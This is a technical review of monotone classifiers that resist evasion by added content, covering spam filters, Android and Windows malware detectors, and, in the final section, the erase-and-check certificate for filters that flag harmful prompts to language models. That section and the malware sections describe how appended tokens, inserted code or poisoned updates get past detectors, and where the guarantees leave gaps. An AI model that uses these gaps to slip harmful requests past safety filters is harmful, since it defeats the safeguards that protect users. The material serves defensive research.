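A filter with a 15 percent false positive rate would lose three legitimate emails a day for someone who receives 20, which few users would accept. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) compared filters by how much spam they missed when they misfiled 0.1 percent of legitimate mail. On the 2007 mail, TREC recorded false positive rates of 0.6 to 0.9 percent for University of Waterloo filters that missed about 0.1 percent of spam. Those filters learned from corrected labels during the test, so the comparison with Fleshman and colleagues' filters is not exact. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative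 review* (2025) gives false positive rates for current commercial products, including 0.00 percent for Bitdefender's and 0.38 percent for Coro's.

A designer could raise the threshold of the non-negative filter to protect legitimate mail, but it would then miss more spam. Designers commonly make this choice. For example, a weaker set of entrants at TREC in 2007 missed 13 to 25 percent of spam but misfiled only 0.3 to 1.2 percent of legitimate mail. How much spam the non-negative filter would still catch at such a setting is unknown. AUC should reflect performance at every threshold, but the paper's AUC values probably reflect only the threshold it used. They are close to the average of the share of spam flagged and the share of legitimate mail passed, which is what AUC equals when it is calculated from the filter's final decisions instead of its scores.

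Fleshman and colleagues suggest using the ordinary model by default and switching to the non-negative one when there are signs of an attack. This would avoid most of the false alarms but weaken the guarantee, because an attacker who doesn't trigger the switch faces only the ordinary model. Flagging whatever either model flags, as Incer and colleagues did for malware, keeps the guarantee, but the non-negative filter would then need a much stricter threshold than the one in the TREC results.

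### Negative scores in SpamAssassin

Operators of mail filters had reached a similar idea 15 years earlier. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, adds up the scores of many rules and by default treats a message as spam if the total is 5 or more. Version 2.50 gave scores as low as −6.6 to signs of ordinary correspondence, such as a quoted reply, a cryptographic signature block or the header of a well-known mail program. An automatic search had chosen these scores because they worked well on collected mail.

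Spammers could forge most of these signs. In *Some negative scores too low in 2.50 evolved scores*, a 2003 SpamAssassin bug report, one administrator describes spam with a total score below zero, not just below the threshold. The developers reduced the size of the negative scores in version 2.54. On one developer's mail, the share of spam caught fell from 87.7 to 86.7 percent, and false alarms rose from 4 to 5 out of about 17,700 legitimate messages. These losses in accuracy were small, but the change was too limited to guarantee robustness, because forgeable rules could still lower a message's score.

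David Skoll, who worked on a commercial mail filter, went further in *Negative scores* (2003). He recommended setting almost all negative rules to zero and listed more than 50 of them. He warned that this might not suit sites that throw away every message scoring 5 or more, since his own product was relatively tolerant of false positives.

For version 2.60, SpamAssassin's developers kept only a few negative rules, all based on features that are hard to forge. A filter can use such rules and still have a robustness certificate if the sender really cannot add those features, as an attacker cannot add Microsoft's signature to a program. Words never meet this condition, because anyone can type them. A filter that also knew whether the recipient had written to the sender before could use this to protect legitimate mail, and might lose much less accuracy than the TREC filters did.

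### Neural networks with non-negative weights

A neural network computes weighted sums in several layers, and all of them must be free of negative weights, since a negative weight in an earlier layer could make an added feature lower the input to the last layer. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, notes that such a network cannot learn a rule of the form "A and B and not C means malware".

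Kouzemtchenko trained an ordinary network and a non-negative one on 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 were malicious. The attack added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares the permissions it needs, among other things. It got 96.7 percent of malware past the ordinary network and none past the non-negative one. Without an attack, both networks missed 6.3 percent of malware, but the false positive rate rose from 0.21 percent to 0.75 percent with non-negative weights. The constraint reduced accuracy far less here than on the TREC mail, though Herzog and colleagues found a much larger loss for monotone trees on other Android apps.

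Kouzemtchenko also tried discouraging negative weights with a penalty instead of banning them. Against the best network of this kind, the attack succeeded for 18.9 percent of malware, more than with the ban, and both error rates were also higher. Another defence, distillation, trains a second network to imitate the softened outputs of a first. This hid the information that the attack uses to choose its next edit, but didn't remove the weakness. The attack succeeded only 3.4 percent of the time against the distilled network, but 95.3 percent of the apps modified to evade the ordinary network also got past the distilled one.

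### The padding that counted as evidence

Fleshman and colleagues also applied the ban on negative weights to two malware detectors that read the raw bytes of Windows programs. One was a logistic regression whose features record whether a file contains particular six-byte sequences. Adding the 41 most harmless-looking sequences got all malware past the ordinary version, but adding sequences never helped against the version without negative weights.

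The other was MalConv, a neural network that uses a lookup table to turn each byte into eight numbers, then slides pattern detectors along the result. For each detector, it keeps the strongest match anywhere in the file. The attack appended an unused section to each of 1,000 malicious programs and filled it with bytes chosen to lower the score. It succeeded for 95.4 percent of programs against the ordinary network and for 0.6 percent against the non-negative one.

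According to the theory, that second figure should have been zero. Fleshman and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to padding. MalConv takes an input of 2.1 million bytes, so it fills the space after a shorter file with a special symbol. The malicious files in the training data were smaller on average than the harmless ones and so had more padding, which the network learned to treat as a weak sign of malware. A new section replaces some of the padding and removes that evidence. The programs that evaded the network were small, and the new section made up half of the edited file. They still evaded it when the section held random bytes, which supports the view that the loss of padding was responsible rather than the choice of bytes.

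The scoring function may have been monotone, as the two-part condition requires, but the feature map was not, because adding bytes reduced the padding. This explanation may be incomplete, because the network keeps only the strongest match for each detector, so the remaining padding should match as well as a longer stretch. Perhaps the detectors responded to the boundary between the file and the padding, which the new section also changes.

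The proposed repair fixes the padding symbol's eight numbers at zero. If the lookup table has no negative numbers either, an appended byte can only raise the numbers at its position, and the proof holds for content added at the end of the file. Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2021), in *Mal2GCN*, argue that the lookup table prevents MalConv from being monotone at all, and cite three studies in which appended content still evaded the non-negative version. Their objection is right about the network as Fleshman and colleagues trained it. It also applies to edits in the middle of a file, where replacing one byte with another can lower the numbers as well as raise them.

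The ban lowered MalConv's detection rate from 97.2 to 88.8 percent and the byte-sequence model's from 98.7 to 88.5 percent. Fleshman and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because antivirus companies would rather miss some malware than block harmless programs. But their reported accuracy, precision and detection rates imply that all four models flagged roughly 7 to 10 percent of harmless files, which is too many for an antivirus product. Fleshman and colleagues note that antivirus companies have more and better training data than they did.

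### When adding text removes a feature

The TREC filters are safe because their features are single words, and adding a word doesn't remove the words around it. But an added word can break up a phrase, just as an added call can break up the sequences of function calls that Incer and colleagues dropped. For example, SpamAssassin's *70 broken rules*, a file that includes disabled rules, has a rule that matches "you", then up to four characters, then "a winner". It matches "you are a winner" but not "you are now a winner". Adding "now" changes the feature from 1 to 0, which lowers the score if the feature's weight is positive.

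Inserted words can split a phrase, so phrases are safe only if the sender can add text at the end and nowhere else. Email doesn't impose that limit. A designer could instead use the feature "contains *you* and, at any later point, *winner*". Inserting words can't remove it, but it also matches much harmless mail. Single words are safe only if the sender can add only whole words. A sender who can insert a character may write "fr-ee", which removes "free" without deleting a letter.

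Inserted code can break up a sequence of bytes just as inserted words can break up a phrase. Fleshman and colleagues expected their approach to keep working if an attacker inserted code between a program's functions, but they didn't test this. Kargarnovin and colleagues inserted harmless-looking code throughout the source of one malicious program and compiled 2,000 variants. An ordinary MalConv network caught 7.15 percent of them, and a non-negative one caught 0.08 percent. They conjecture that the insertions broke up the byte sequences that the network detects. The non-negative network can't use signs that a program is harmless, so it depends entirely on such sequences, and losing them could reduce its accuracy more. However, all the variants came from a single program, and the non-negative network missed about 16 percent of unmodified malware, so it may have given this program a low score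 even before the code was inserted.

Added text lowers word proportions, just as it lowers the shares in a byte histogram. If "free" occurs twice in a 50-word message, appending 150 other words reduces its share from 4 percent to 1 percent. Fleshman and colleagues write that their argument extends to features that aren't yes-or-no as long as they are never negative. That condition isn't sufficient, because a proportion is never negative but can still fall. Spambase, a widely used dataset from 1999, has some features that additions can lower and some that they can't. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 11 AML in Spam Filtering, URL Detection, Cyber Physical Systems* (2023) lists features including word frequencies, the average length of runs of capital letters and the total number of capitals. A sender can lower the average by adding a few isolated capitals, but additions can't lower the total.

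Averages can be harder to spot inside a network. Kargarnovin and colleagues built their own detector, which represents a program by its functions and counts the library calls and text strings in each. With non-negative weights throughout, it caught all 2,000 variants. Their proof covers code inserted into existing functions. But the network averages its results over all functions, so an attacker could lower the average by adding many nearly empty ones. Summing the results instead would prevent this, but large harmless programs would then get high scores just because of their size.

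## A set-based malware detector that keeps the strongest evidence

Keeping only the largest value avoids most of the problems that averages and sums cause in a monotone detector. Chistyakov and colleagues did this too, but they had to ban negative weights in the earlier steps. MalSets, an Android malware detector from Herzog and colleagues, does not constrain that part of the network, because it processes the features separately before comparing them.

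### How an ordinary network adds up evidence

MalSets uses Drebin, a tool that examines an app without running it and lists its features as text strings. These include the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses it contains. The median app has 199 strings and the largest has 36,265. The order of the strings doesn't matter, so MalSets treats each app as a set of strings.

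Most detectors based on Drebin select a vocabulary from the training data, often of 10,000 strings, and have one yes-or-no input for each string. One of these detectors, DeepDrebin, is a plain neural network. Each unit in its first layer has a weight for every string in the vocabulary and adds up the weights of the strings in an app. DeepDrebin is therefore equivalent to a model that looks up a list of 200 numbers for each string in the app, one per unit, and adds the lists together. Herzog and colleagues confirmed this by converting trained networks into that form and getting exactly the same results.

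An attacker can exploit the sums in two ways. One is to cancel evidence of malware by adding features with negative weights. Suppose a unit has a weight of +2 for permission to send text messages, +1 for reading the contact list and −4 for a popular game library. Malware with the first two features gives a total of 3. If the attacker adds the game library, the total falls to −1. The network replaces negative totals with zero, so this unit no longer contributes any evidence of malware.

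The other is accumulation. Some units respond to harmless features and lower the final score. Each added harmless feature raises these units' totals a little, and an attacker can keep adding features until the totals outweigh the evidence of malware.

Both effects appeared when Herzog and colleagues attacked DeepDrebin. On average, units that indicated malware were active in 28 percent of the apps before the attack and 13 percent after it. For units that indicated a harmless app, the share rose from 18 to 29 percent.

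### Separate strings, largest values

MalSets calculates a score in three steps:

1. A text encoder, a ready-made model from OpenAI, turns each string into 3,072 numbers. A small neural network then reduces these to 200 numbers, none of them negative.
2. For each of the 200 positions, called channels, MalSets keeps the largest number that any of the app's strings has there.
3. It multiplies each of these 200 values by a non-negative weight, adds up the results and adds a bias. If the score is above zero, it flags the app.

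Let S be the set of strings in an app and A the set that an attacker adds. Let rⱼ(S) be the largest value in channel j, wⱼ the weight of that channel and b the bias. The proof takes two lines:

rⱼ(S ∪ A) = max(rⱼ(S), rⱼ(A)) ≥ rⱼ(S) for every channel j

b + Σ wⱼ rⱼ(S ∪ A) ≥ b + Σ wⱼ rⱼ(S), because every wⱼ ≥ 0

These lines match the two parts of the condition from Gimenez and colleagues. The network in step 1 can have negative weights because it processes each string alone, so adding a string doesn't change the numbers of the old ones. The proof would fail if the network processed the strings together, or if the software cut off long lists and an added string pushed an old one out.

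The spam defence by Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge also divided its input into parts, but each part was a segment of many words, whereas each part in MalSets is a single string. Herzog and colleagues point out that words appended to a segment could still lower its score.

A version with two channels shows how the steps work together. Suppose four strings have these values:

| String | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
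|---|---|---|
| Permission to send text messages | 3 | 0 |
| Call that reads the phone's ID | 1 | 2 |
| Game library | 0 | 1 |
| Address of a map service | 0 | 5 |

The monotone model has weights of 2 and 1 and a bias of −6. An unconstrained model has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −2.

| App | Largest values | Monotone model | Unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware: text messages, phone ID | 3, 2 | 2, flag | 2, flag |
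| Malware with game library added | 3, 2 | 2, flag | 2, flag |
| Malware with map address added | 3, 5 | 5, flag | −1, pass |
| Harmless app: game library, map address | 0, 5 | −1, pass | −7, pass |

The game library changes nothing, because other strings already have higher values in both channels. The map address raises channel 2, which helps the attacker only if that channel has a negative weight. Using the largest values also keeps big harmless apps from getting high scores just because they contain many strings. An app with ten strings that each have the values 1 and 1 would score −3 in the monotone model, but 24 if the model added the values.

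The text encoder solves a separate problem, which is that a detector with a fixed vocabulary ignores every string outside it. A vocabulary of 10,000 strings covers only 28 percent of the strings in a typical app from the training year, and 85 percent of the distinct strings in later apps never occurred in that year. The encoder can turn any string into numbers, including a new one.

### Testing on four years of apps

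Herzog and colleagues tested the detectors on an extended version of Hypercube, a dataset from *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) designed to avoid common biases. All of Hypercube's apps come from Google Play, and an app counts as malware if at least two antivirus products flagged it. The extended version has 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malware. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on the apps from 2021 and updated it every month with correct labels for 400 new apps, in most cases those it was least certain about. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

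The main measure is F1, which combines the detection rate D with the precision P, the share of flagged apps that are malware:

F1 = 2PD / (P + D)

Flagging every app in the test period would give a detection rate of 100 percent and a precision of 9.5 percent, for an F1 of about 17. Detectors with the same F1 can have very different false positive rates. For example, a detector with an F1 of 38.4 could catch 31 percent of malware while flagging about 3 percent of harmless apps, or catch 53 percent while flagging about 13 percent.

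Scores on this dataset are low for every detector. Chow and colleagues found that five well-known detectors averaged between 27 and 46 on the first version of Hypercube, compared with 72 to 91 on an older dataset. That dataset took its harmless apps from Google Play and most of its malware from elsewhere, so a detector could do well by recognising where an app came from. In one of their experiments, a detector scored 94 when the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malware from other stores, but 8 when they swapped the sources in the test data.

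Herzog and colleagues tested each detector against five add-only attackers, who could insert up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps:

- The weakest chose fragments at random and knew nothing about the detector.
- Another also chose at random, but only among fragments that add a feature the detector uses.
- Two attackers, based on published attacks called EvadeDroid and AdvDroidZero, used the detector's scores on test apps to guide their choices.
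- The strongest knew the whole model and always added the fragment that lowered the score most.

No attack succeeded against MalSets, as the proof guarantees, so the attacks only test whether the software matches the mathematics. Such tests can still be useful, and one exposed the padding flaw in the non-negative version of MalConv. The MalSets test was narrower because it relied on a list of the features each fragment adds instead of re-analysing every modified app. It therefore checked the scoring but not the assumption that Drebin still extracts every original string after a real edit.

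### Which layers need the constraint

Herzog and colleagues changed DeepDrebin into MalSets one step at a time to find out what each part of the design contributes. The evasion column shows the share of detected malware that the strongest attacker got past each model, averaged over the test months.

| Model | Strings used | F1, no attack | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 10,000 | 37.5 | 100% |
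| DeepDrebin, non-negative output layer | 10,000 | 17.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin, non-negative in every layer | 10,000 | 13.1 | 0% |
| Largest values, unconstrained | 10,000 | 45.7 | 99.5% |
| Largest values, non-negative output layer | 10,000 | 36.9 | 0% |
| Largest values and text encoder, unconstrained | All | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | All | 38.4 | 0% |
| MalSets with sums instead of largest values | All | 36.3 | 0% |

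A non-negative output layer made DeepDrebin much less accurate without making it any harder to evade. In the cancellation example, adding the game library lowered a unit's value from 3 to 0. If the output layer gives that unit a positive weight, the final score falls too. The example contradicts a claim in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that a network is safe if the last layer's inputs and weights are non-negative. That paper's own models aren't affected, because they had the constraint in every layer.

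MalSets needs the constraint only in its output layer because the largest values can't fall. Using sums instead of maximums would also work with the same small network in step 1, because it produces no negative numbers, but sums lowered F1 by about 2 points.

Requiring non-negative weights in every layer of DeepDrebin stopped all evasion but left it with an F1 of 13.1, lower than flagging every app would score. The constraint alone cannot explain this, because a linear model with non-negative weights reached 23.6 on the same features, and a non-negative network can reproduce any such model by passing its sum from layer to layer. Better training should therefore have raised the network's score to at least about 23.6. Kouzemtchenko's similar network lost far less accuracy on other Android apps.

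The text encoder matters less than it may seem. With the vocabulary fixed at 10,000 strings, a simple lookup table for each string gave better F1 than the encoder, both with and without the constraint. With 100,000 strings, a monotone model with a lookup table reached 40.5, slightly more than MalSets. However, MalSets's confidence was a more reliable guide to which of its decisions were correct. Since OpenAI released the encoder in 2024, during the test period, Herzog and colleagues also tried three older encoders in the unconstrained model. Their best versions scored between 48.1 and 49.1, so the result doesn't depend on a recent language model.

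### Monotone trees on the same features

Herzog and colleagues also tested monotone decision trees like those of Incer and colleagues, but built them with LightGBM. The monotonicity constraint lowered F1 from 38.1 to 23.9. Both the ordinary and the monotone trees used the same 10,000 features, so missing features can't explain the drop, though they might have in the earlier comparison.

A vocabulary of 100,000 strings raised the monotone trees' score to 28.2, still about 10 points below MalSets. Part of this gap probably comes from training, because Herzog and colleagues gave malware extra weight to compensate for its rarity when they trained MalSets, but not when they trained the trees. When they trained MalSets with DeepDrebin's settings, its F1 on the first half of 2022 fell from 76.9 to 65.8. Extra weight on malware, or a lower threshold, might have helped the monotone trees too.

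Monotonicity also lowers the F1 of MalSets, by 9.7 points, or 20 percent, compared with the unconstrained version. The loss was 37 percent for the trees and 23 percent for the linear model. MalSets does so much better than other monotone detectors partly because its design was more accurate before Herzog and colleagues added the constraint.

### What "state-of-the-art" covers

Herzog and colleagues describe the performance of MalSets as state-of-the-art, and in their main comparison it has the highest F1 among detectors that no attack evaded. But when nobody attacks, two of the twelve earlier detectors score higher. The best, with an F1 of 43.6, comes from *DRMD* (2025) and uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its decisions. It can normally decline to classify an app, but Herzog and colleagues turned this option off so that every detector classified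 every app. An ordinary random forest scored 38.3, about the same as MalSets.

How the detectors rank under attack depends on whether they can learn from the attacks. If the monthly updates never include the attacked apps, the strongest attacker reduces the F1 of the unconstrained version of MalSets from 48.1 to 2.3. Even random fragments reduce it to 29.2.

In another test, the attacker modified all the malware from January 2022 onwards, and the modified apps could enter the updates. One version of the attacker stopped as soon as an app passed. These apps often end up close to the threshold, where the detector is uncertain and analysts are likely to check them. The other version kept adding fragments until the detector was confident enough that analysts would probably not check the app.

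| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, attacker stops at first pass | F1, attacker also avoids checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.6 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| Unconstrained twin of MalSets | 48.1 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Ordinary trees | 38.1 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| Monotone trees | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |

With the updates, attacks succeeded on about 25 percent of the malware that the unconstrained twin detected, compared with 96.5 percent when it did not learn from attacked apps. MalSets' F1 score was 2 to 8 points higher than the twin's in these tests, but 10 points lower when there was no attack. An operator who expects few attacks and has analysts to label 400 apps a month may reasonably prefer the twin. The case for MalSets is much stronger where attacks are common and attacked apps seldom reach the analysts.

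### How much error the features force

A monotone detector that flags a malicious app must also flag any harmless app that contains all of its features. The share of malware for which the data contains such a harmless app is therefore a measure of the forced error. Herzog and colleagues word their measurement loosely, but they appear to have counted exactly this:

| Strings used | Share of malware affected |
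|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 14% |
| All | 3% |

With a small vocabulary, malware can lose the strings that distinguish it from harmless apps. A larger vocabulary restores some of them.

These percentages are not error rates, because one large harmless app may contain all the features of hundreds of small malicious ones. A monotone detector could catch all of those malicious apps and wrongly flag only the one harmless app, so 32 percent doesn't mean that it has to miss a third of the malware.

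The true figure for MalSets may be higher than 3 percent, because MalSets compares apps by 200 channel values rather than by their full sets of strings. *Monotone and Separable Set Functions* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2025) studies when such values can show exactly whether one set contains another. If the number of possible strings is unlimited, no fixed number of channels is enough. Even with a large finite vocabulary, sets of up to k strings need at least 2k channels. The 200 channels of MalSets could therefore be enough only for apps with at most 100 strings, about half the number in the median app.

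Their proof uses the string in the vocabulary with the highest value for each channel. An app with just these strings, at most 200 of them, has the highest possible value in every channel. MalSets would have to score it at least as high as every piece of malware made from the same vocabulary, even malware that shares no strings with it. Real harmless apps are unlikely to be this extreme, but some may exceed a malicious app in all 200 channels without containing all its strings.

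The overlap also accounts for little of the accuracy that MalSets loses. With the text encoder and 10,000 strings, the constraint lowered F1 by 7.9 points, from 42.9 to 35.0. With all strings, the overlap fell from 32 to 3 percent, but the constraint lowered F1 by 9.7 points, from 48.1 to 38.4.

One likely reason is that many strings are unique to one app or a small group of apps. If a malicious app has a component with an unusual name, no harmless app contains all of that app's strings, which removes the overlap. A better feature map can thus remove a forced error, but it doesn't necessarily make the right answer easy to learn. If the name never occurred in the training data, it may not help the detector judge whether the app is malicious. The detector then has to rely on more common strings, and it can't use signs of harmlessness to correct a false alarm.

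### Removed strings, other apps and poisoned data

The proof covers only additions, but MalSets uses some strings that attackers can easily change. Drebin's features include web addresses, for example, which Incer and colleagues left out of their detector. Replacing an address removes the old string, and the score can fall if that string had the largest value in any channel. At most 200 strings determine an app's score, so a few well-chosen removals might be enough for evasion, though Herzog and colleagues didn't test this.

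The MalSets paper states that monotonicity makes the detector robust to the removal of harmless features, but the proof doesn't support this. If adding a string can raise the score, removing it can lower the score. In the two-channel example, an app with only the text message permission and the map address scores 5. Removing the map address, which is harmless, lowers the score to 0, and the app passes.

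All the results come from one dataset and one app store. Chow and colleagues found that a detector trained on Google Play apps scored 81 on other apps from that store, but 26 on apps from other stores. MalSets would still be monotone on apps from other stores, but it might flag much less malware. Detectors for Windows programs often combine sets of features with byte histograms and values from the file header. Additions can lower some of those values, so using MalSets for the feature sets would not protect the whole detector.

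The monthly updates create another weakness. Each version of MalSets is monotone, but nothing guarantees that an app flagged in March will still be flagged after the April update. An attacker could exploit this by poisoning the training data, for example by publishing harmless apps that contain strings typical of malware. Analysts would correctly label these apps harmless, and the next update could reduce the influence of those strings. Malware that contains them might then evade detection without any changes. In the tests with updates, the attacker only modified malware to evade the current model. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge the danger of poisoning and leave defences to future work.

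## A prompt filter that checks shortened copies of the input

The detectors described so far are monotone because of how they calculate a score. Running an ordinary filter several times on each input can give a similar guarantee. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) do this in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* for filters meant to flag harmful prompts (requests to chatbots and other language models) before the model answers them. Senders can sometimes get past such a filter by adding text, much as spammers added good words, although here the added text may make no sense to a person.

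The method, called erase-and-check, makes shortened copies of the prompt by erasing up to d tokens (the words and pieces of words into which a language model divides text). It then runs the filter on the full prompt and on every copy, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

### Restoring the original prompt

Suppose each word is one token, and a filter flags "Explain how to steal a car" but passes "Explain how to steal a car lamp seven under". With d = 4, erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt and on four copies, which leave out the last one, two, three and four words respectively. The copy without the last three words is the original request, which the filter flags, so erase-and-check flags the prompt.

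The defender doesn't need to know which tokens the attacker added, because erase-and-check tries every possibility. Kumar and colleagues define three attacker models, each with its own set of copies:

- If the attacker can add text only at the end, the method erases the last token, the last two, and so on up to the last d.
- If the attacker can insert one block of text anywhere, it erases every run of up to d neighbouring tokens.
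- If the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, it erases every set of up to d tokens, wherever they are.

The same proof works for all three. Let P be a prompt that the filter flags, and let P′ be P with at most d added tokens. One of the copies of P′ that erase-and-check makes has exactly those added tokens erased, so that copy is P. The filter flags it, and one flagged copy is enough for erase-and-check to flag P′. The proof holds however the filter works, so the filter can be a neural network with negative weights.

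Some filters can give different answers to the same prompt. With such a filter, erase-and-check is guaranteed to be at least as likely to flag P′ as the filter is to flag P in a single run. Unless the filter flags P with probability 1, a sender who keeps submitting the same prompt may eventually get it through.

### An ordinary filter made monotone

Erase-and-check flags a text if an attacker could have made it by editing a text that the filter flags. It keeps all of the filter's detections but flags more harmless texts. The construction adapted from Krishnaswamy and colleagues instead stops flagging any text that an attacker could edit to get past the original filter, so it loses some of the filter's detections.

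With a fixed d, the guarantee applies only to prompts that the underlying filter flags. Suppose d is 4 and the filter does not flag a certain prompt, but erase-and-check does, only because of a copy with four tokens erased. If the sender adds another token, recovering the flagged text would require erasing five tokens, so the prompt may pass.

With no limit on d, the filter would be fully monotone, so it would flag every text that contains the tokens of a flagged prompt in order, even with other tokens between them. This would be useless against scattered tokens, because a long article contains the tokens of many short requests in the right order. But removing the limit is practical for text added at the end. A 30-token prompt has only 30 beginnings, including the whole prompt, and checking all of them covers endings of any length. Chistyakov and colleagues scored running programs in much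 the same way, by the highest value reached at any point in the log.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that, in an idealised version of this setting, a certificate covers either nothing or endings of any length. They warn that an unlimited certificate can mislead, because a short ending may change what a prompt asks for. In one of their examples, the ending instructs the model to refuse the request and explain why it is dangerous. The filter would have to flag the resulting prompt even if, like the bank's warning that quotes a fraudulent message, it is harmless.

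### Why false alarms grow with the number of copies

The number of copies the filter must check varies widely across the three attacker models. For a 30-token prompt and endings of up to 20 tokens, it checks the full prompt and 20 copies. For a single block of up to 20 tokens, there are 410 copies, because a one-token block can start in 30 places, a two-token block in 29, and so on down to 11 for a 20-token block. For up to three scattered tokens, there are 4,525 copies, since there are 30 ways to erase one token, 435 ways to erase two and 4,060 ways to erase three.

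Every check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If each check had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in m checks would be 1 − 0.999^m.

| Added text | Checks for a 30-token prompt | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | 2% |
| One block of up to 20 tokens | 411 | 34% |
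| Up to 3 scattered tokens | 4,526 | 99% |

In practice, the checks on different copies of a prompt are not independent. Most copies of a question about solar energy are still recognisably about solar energy, so a filter that passes one will usually pass the others. False alarms are then concentrated on a small number of prompts, and the filter wrongly flags fewer harmless prompts than the table suggests.

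Two other effects can cause more errors. Many copies are broken sentences, and a filter trained on whole sentences may make more mistakes on them. Erasing words can also turn a harmless prompt into a harmful one. Without its first five words, "Why is it wrong to write a threatening letter?" becomes "write a threatening letter?" A good filter should flag that copy, so improving the filter's accuracy would not prevent the false alarm on the original prompt.

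Longer prompts need many more checks. For a prompt of 500 tokens, about the length of a one-page letter, the filter needs 9,811 checks to try removing every block of up to 20 tokens, and more than 20 million to try removing every set of three scattered tokens.

### Tests on harmful and harmless prompts

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. One was Llama 2, a general language model, which they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful" and to choose "not harmful" if a request was unclear or too short. The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model trained for this task. Its training data included shortened copies of harmless prompts, labelled as harmless, to reduce false alarms. They did not add shortened harmful prompts, because a harmful request may stop being harmful when part of it is missing.

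The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a research collection of 520 such prompts. Llama 2 flagged 92 percent of them, a figure averaged over 60,000 runs because its answers vary. DistilBERT flagged all 120 that Kumar and colleagues had kept out of its training and validation data. With so few prompts, a true miss rate of up to about 2.5 percent is still plausible.

These figures are also the certified detection rates of erase-and-check, for every d and all three attacker models, because the proof depends only on whether the filter flags the original prompt, which does not depend on d. Raising d extends the guarantee to longer additions, but it causes more false alarms and takes more time. The guarantee matters for a filter like DistilBERT, whose detection rate without erasing fell from 100 percent to zero when Kumar and colleagues attacked it with 12 added tokens.

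The test for false alarms used 520 harmless prompts written by ChatGPT. With d = 20, the version of erase-and-check for added endings passed 97 percent of them when it used Llama 2. When it used DistilBERT, it passed 98 percent of a test set of 120 harmless prompts.

Llama 2 was too slow and too inaccurate for large values of d under the other two attacker models, inserted blocks and scattered tokens. Its accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster for inserted blocks than for endings. Kumar and colleagues tested it with blocks of up to 12 tokens on 200 prompts, and with up to three scattered tokens on 100 prompts. DistilBERT did much better on its 120 test prompts. The times are averages on a single A100 data-centre processor.

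| Added text | d | Harmless prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0 | 100% | 0.02 |
| One block | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| One block | 20 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| One block | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Scattered tokens | 0 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Scattered tokens | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Scattered tokens | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Scattered tokens | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

The results for scattered tokens show that real checks are far from independent. A 14-token prompt has 1,471 versions to check when d is 4, so the 120 prompts required well over 100,000 checks, and none produced a false alarm. Training on shortened copies probably explains much of this.

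In the one-block results, allowing for longer additions adds little computation because the test prompts were so short, averaging about 14 tokens. A prompt of that length needs 96 checks when d is 10 and at most 106 for any larger d, since the erased block can't be longer than the prompt. A letter or a page of code would need far more checks, and the tests provide little evidence of how often the filter would raise a false alarm on inputs that long.

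The harmless prompts were also easy to recognise. They include requests to describe the life of Marie Curie and the folklore of Halloween, and no part of such a request looks harmful. Real users also ask about medicines, computer security and crime novels, and the false positive rate on those prompts could be much higher, particularly for requests that become harmful when a few words are removed.

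Kumar and colleagues also tried faster versions that don't check every copy. One checks a random 30 percent of the copies with shortened endings. It detected more than 90 percent of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each, but it loses the certificate because the sample includes the original prompt only about three times in ten. The detection rate was still high because the filter happened to flag other copies, and a different attack might avoid that.

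### One flag or a majority vote

Randomized smoothing, the most common way to certify large neural networks, classifies many altered copies of an input and takes a vote. Kumar and colleagues compared erase-and-check with a vote over the same shortened copies, for attacks that add text to the end of a prompt.

With d = 20, the filter checks 21 texts. If the attacker has added 20 tokens, only one of these texts is the original prompt, and the other 20 still contain some of the added tokens. In the worst case, the filter flags only the original. A majority vote would then let the prompt through, but erase-and-check rejects it because a single flag is enough.

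A vote can withstand at most d/2 added tokens. With 10 added tokens, 10 texts still contain some of them, and the other 11 consist of the original prompt or its beginning. The filter would have to flag all 11, including the original without its last 10 tokens. Harmful prompts in AdvBench average 16 tokens, so this version would often have only about six left and might not look harmful. If the filter flags s texts when nobody has attacked the prompt, the vote can withstand an added ending of at most s − 1 or d/2 tokens, whichever is smaller, rounded down.

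On 50 prompts from AdvBench, even this best case for the vote was far below erase-and-check's certified detection rate. But the comparison covers only harmful prompts. A vote is much less likely to flag a harmless prompt, since one mistaken flag among 21 doesn't change the result. It can also certify that a harmless prompt will stay unflagged, which erase-and-check doesn't do.

### When the original prompt is not intact

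The proof requires P′ to contain all the tokens of P in their original order. If the sender replaces "steal" with another word, erasing tokens can't restore it. Kumar and colleagues leave certificates for changed prompts to future work. A sender can also start with a prompt that the filter doesn't flag, such as one of the 8 percent of AdvBench requests that Llama 2 missed.

Even an attacker who only adds text may make edits that the guarantee doesn't cover. The version for endings doesn't cover text placed before the prompt, which is just as easy to add. The version for one block covers text before or after the prompt, but not both at once. Kumar and colleagues extended the filter to two blocks, which roughly squares the number of copies. On 30 harmless prompts, with blocks of up to six tokens, accuracy fell and running time rose much faster than with one block.

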